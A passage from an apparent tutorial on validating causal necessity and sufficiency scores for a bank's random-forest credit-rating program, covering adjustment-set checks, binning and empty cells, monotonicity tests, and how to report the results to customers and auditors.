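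If a graph permits several adjustment sets, an analyst can check them against one another by comparing their estimates. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives an example in which adjusting for either of two variables, or for both, is enough. If the graph is missing some arrows, one of the variables may not be enough on its own, but in this example the pair works whenever any of the three sets does. A clear difference between the estimates is a sign that the graph is wrong, and adjusting for both variables is then the safer choice.

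The next check is to compare each score with its unadjusted version. If a feature has causes in the graph but the two scores agree to several decimal places, the program may have used P(o | x) instead of adjusting, and the analyst should check which variables it adjusted for. If the scores differ widely, the result depends heavily on the arrows into that feature, so those are the ones to verify.

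The analyst should also vary the number of bins, separately for the scored feature and for the variables in the adjustment set. The global score tends to rise with more bins for the scored feature, even if that feature has no effect. A score for a fixed change, such as from the 25th to the 75th percentile, avoids this problem. If the score keeps changing as the adjustment variables are binned more finely, the coarse bins had left some confounding. The analyst can then use more bins for those variables or a regression on their original values.

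Finer bins also leave more cells empty. If Shiga Bank distinguishes 20 industries, capital's score needs 200 cells, with an average of 70 companies each. The score for sales needs 20,000 cells, more than the number of companies. The most useful figure is the share of companies in groups that have no record for one of the two values being compared. If 10% of companies are in groups where only one of the two cells is empty, the contrast could be anywhere in a range 0.10 wide. If that range is wide enough to change the ranking, the analyst should merge bins, find a smaller valid adjustment set, or run the classifier on the missing combinations.

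The last check is for monotonicity. For sales, the analyst can move every company up one bin, rerun the forest and count how many ratings fall from high to low. A random forest will probably produce a few such cases. If there are many, the report should give bounds on Nec, Suf and Nesuf instead of single numbers. This test doesn't work for capital, because capital affects sales, or for industry, which has no natural order, so bounds are safer for both.

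Passing every check doesn't prove that a score is right. In Li and colleagues' simulations with 20 variables, all the plans that were required to work under 80% of the graphs passed a second check with fresh samples from the fitted models. Yet fewer than half of these plans worked under the model that generated the data.

### What to tell customers and auditors

A customer should know about any assumption that would change the advice, but doesn't need to see the graph. In the running example, a company with small capital and a low rating has a Suf for capital of 0.54 if capital raises sales and 0.24 if sales raise capital. The bank could write, "With more capital, a company like yours would have a 54% chance of a high rating if the extra capital also increased its sales. If it didn't, the chance would be about 24%." The letter should add that these figures describe the bank's program, and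 that sales may take time to respond.

An auditor needs enough detail to repeat the calculation, including the target, the source of every arrow, the arrows the analyst ruled out and why, any suspected hidden causes, and the adjustment set for each score. The report should also show where the program used unadjusted frequencies, how many cells were empty, and how the scores changed under other graphs.

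Li and colleagues recommend that advice to applicants state the share of graph weight under which an action works and name the graphs under which it fails. They warn that this share isn't the probability that the action will succeed. An action that works under four of five graphs will still fail if the fifth is the true one.
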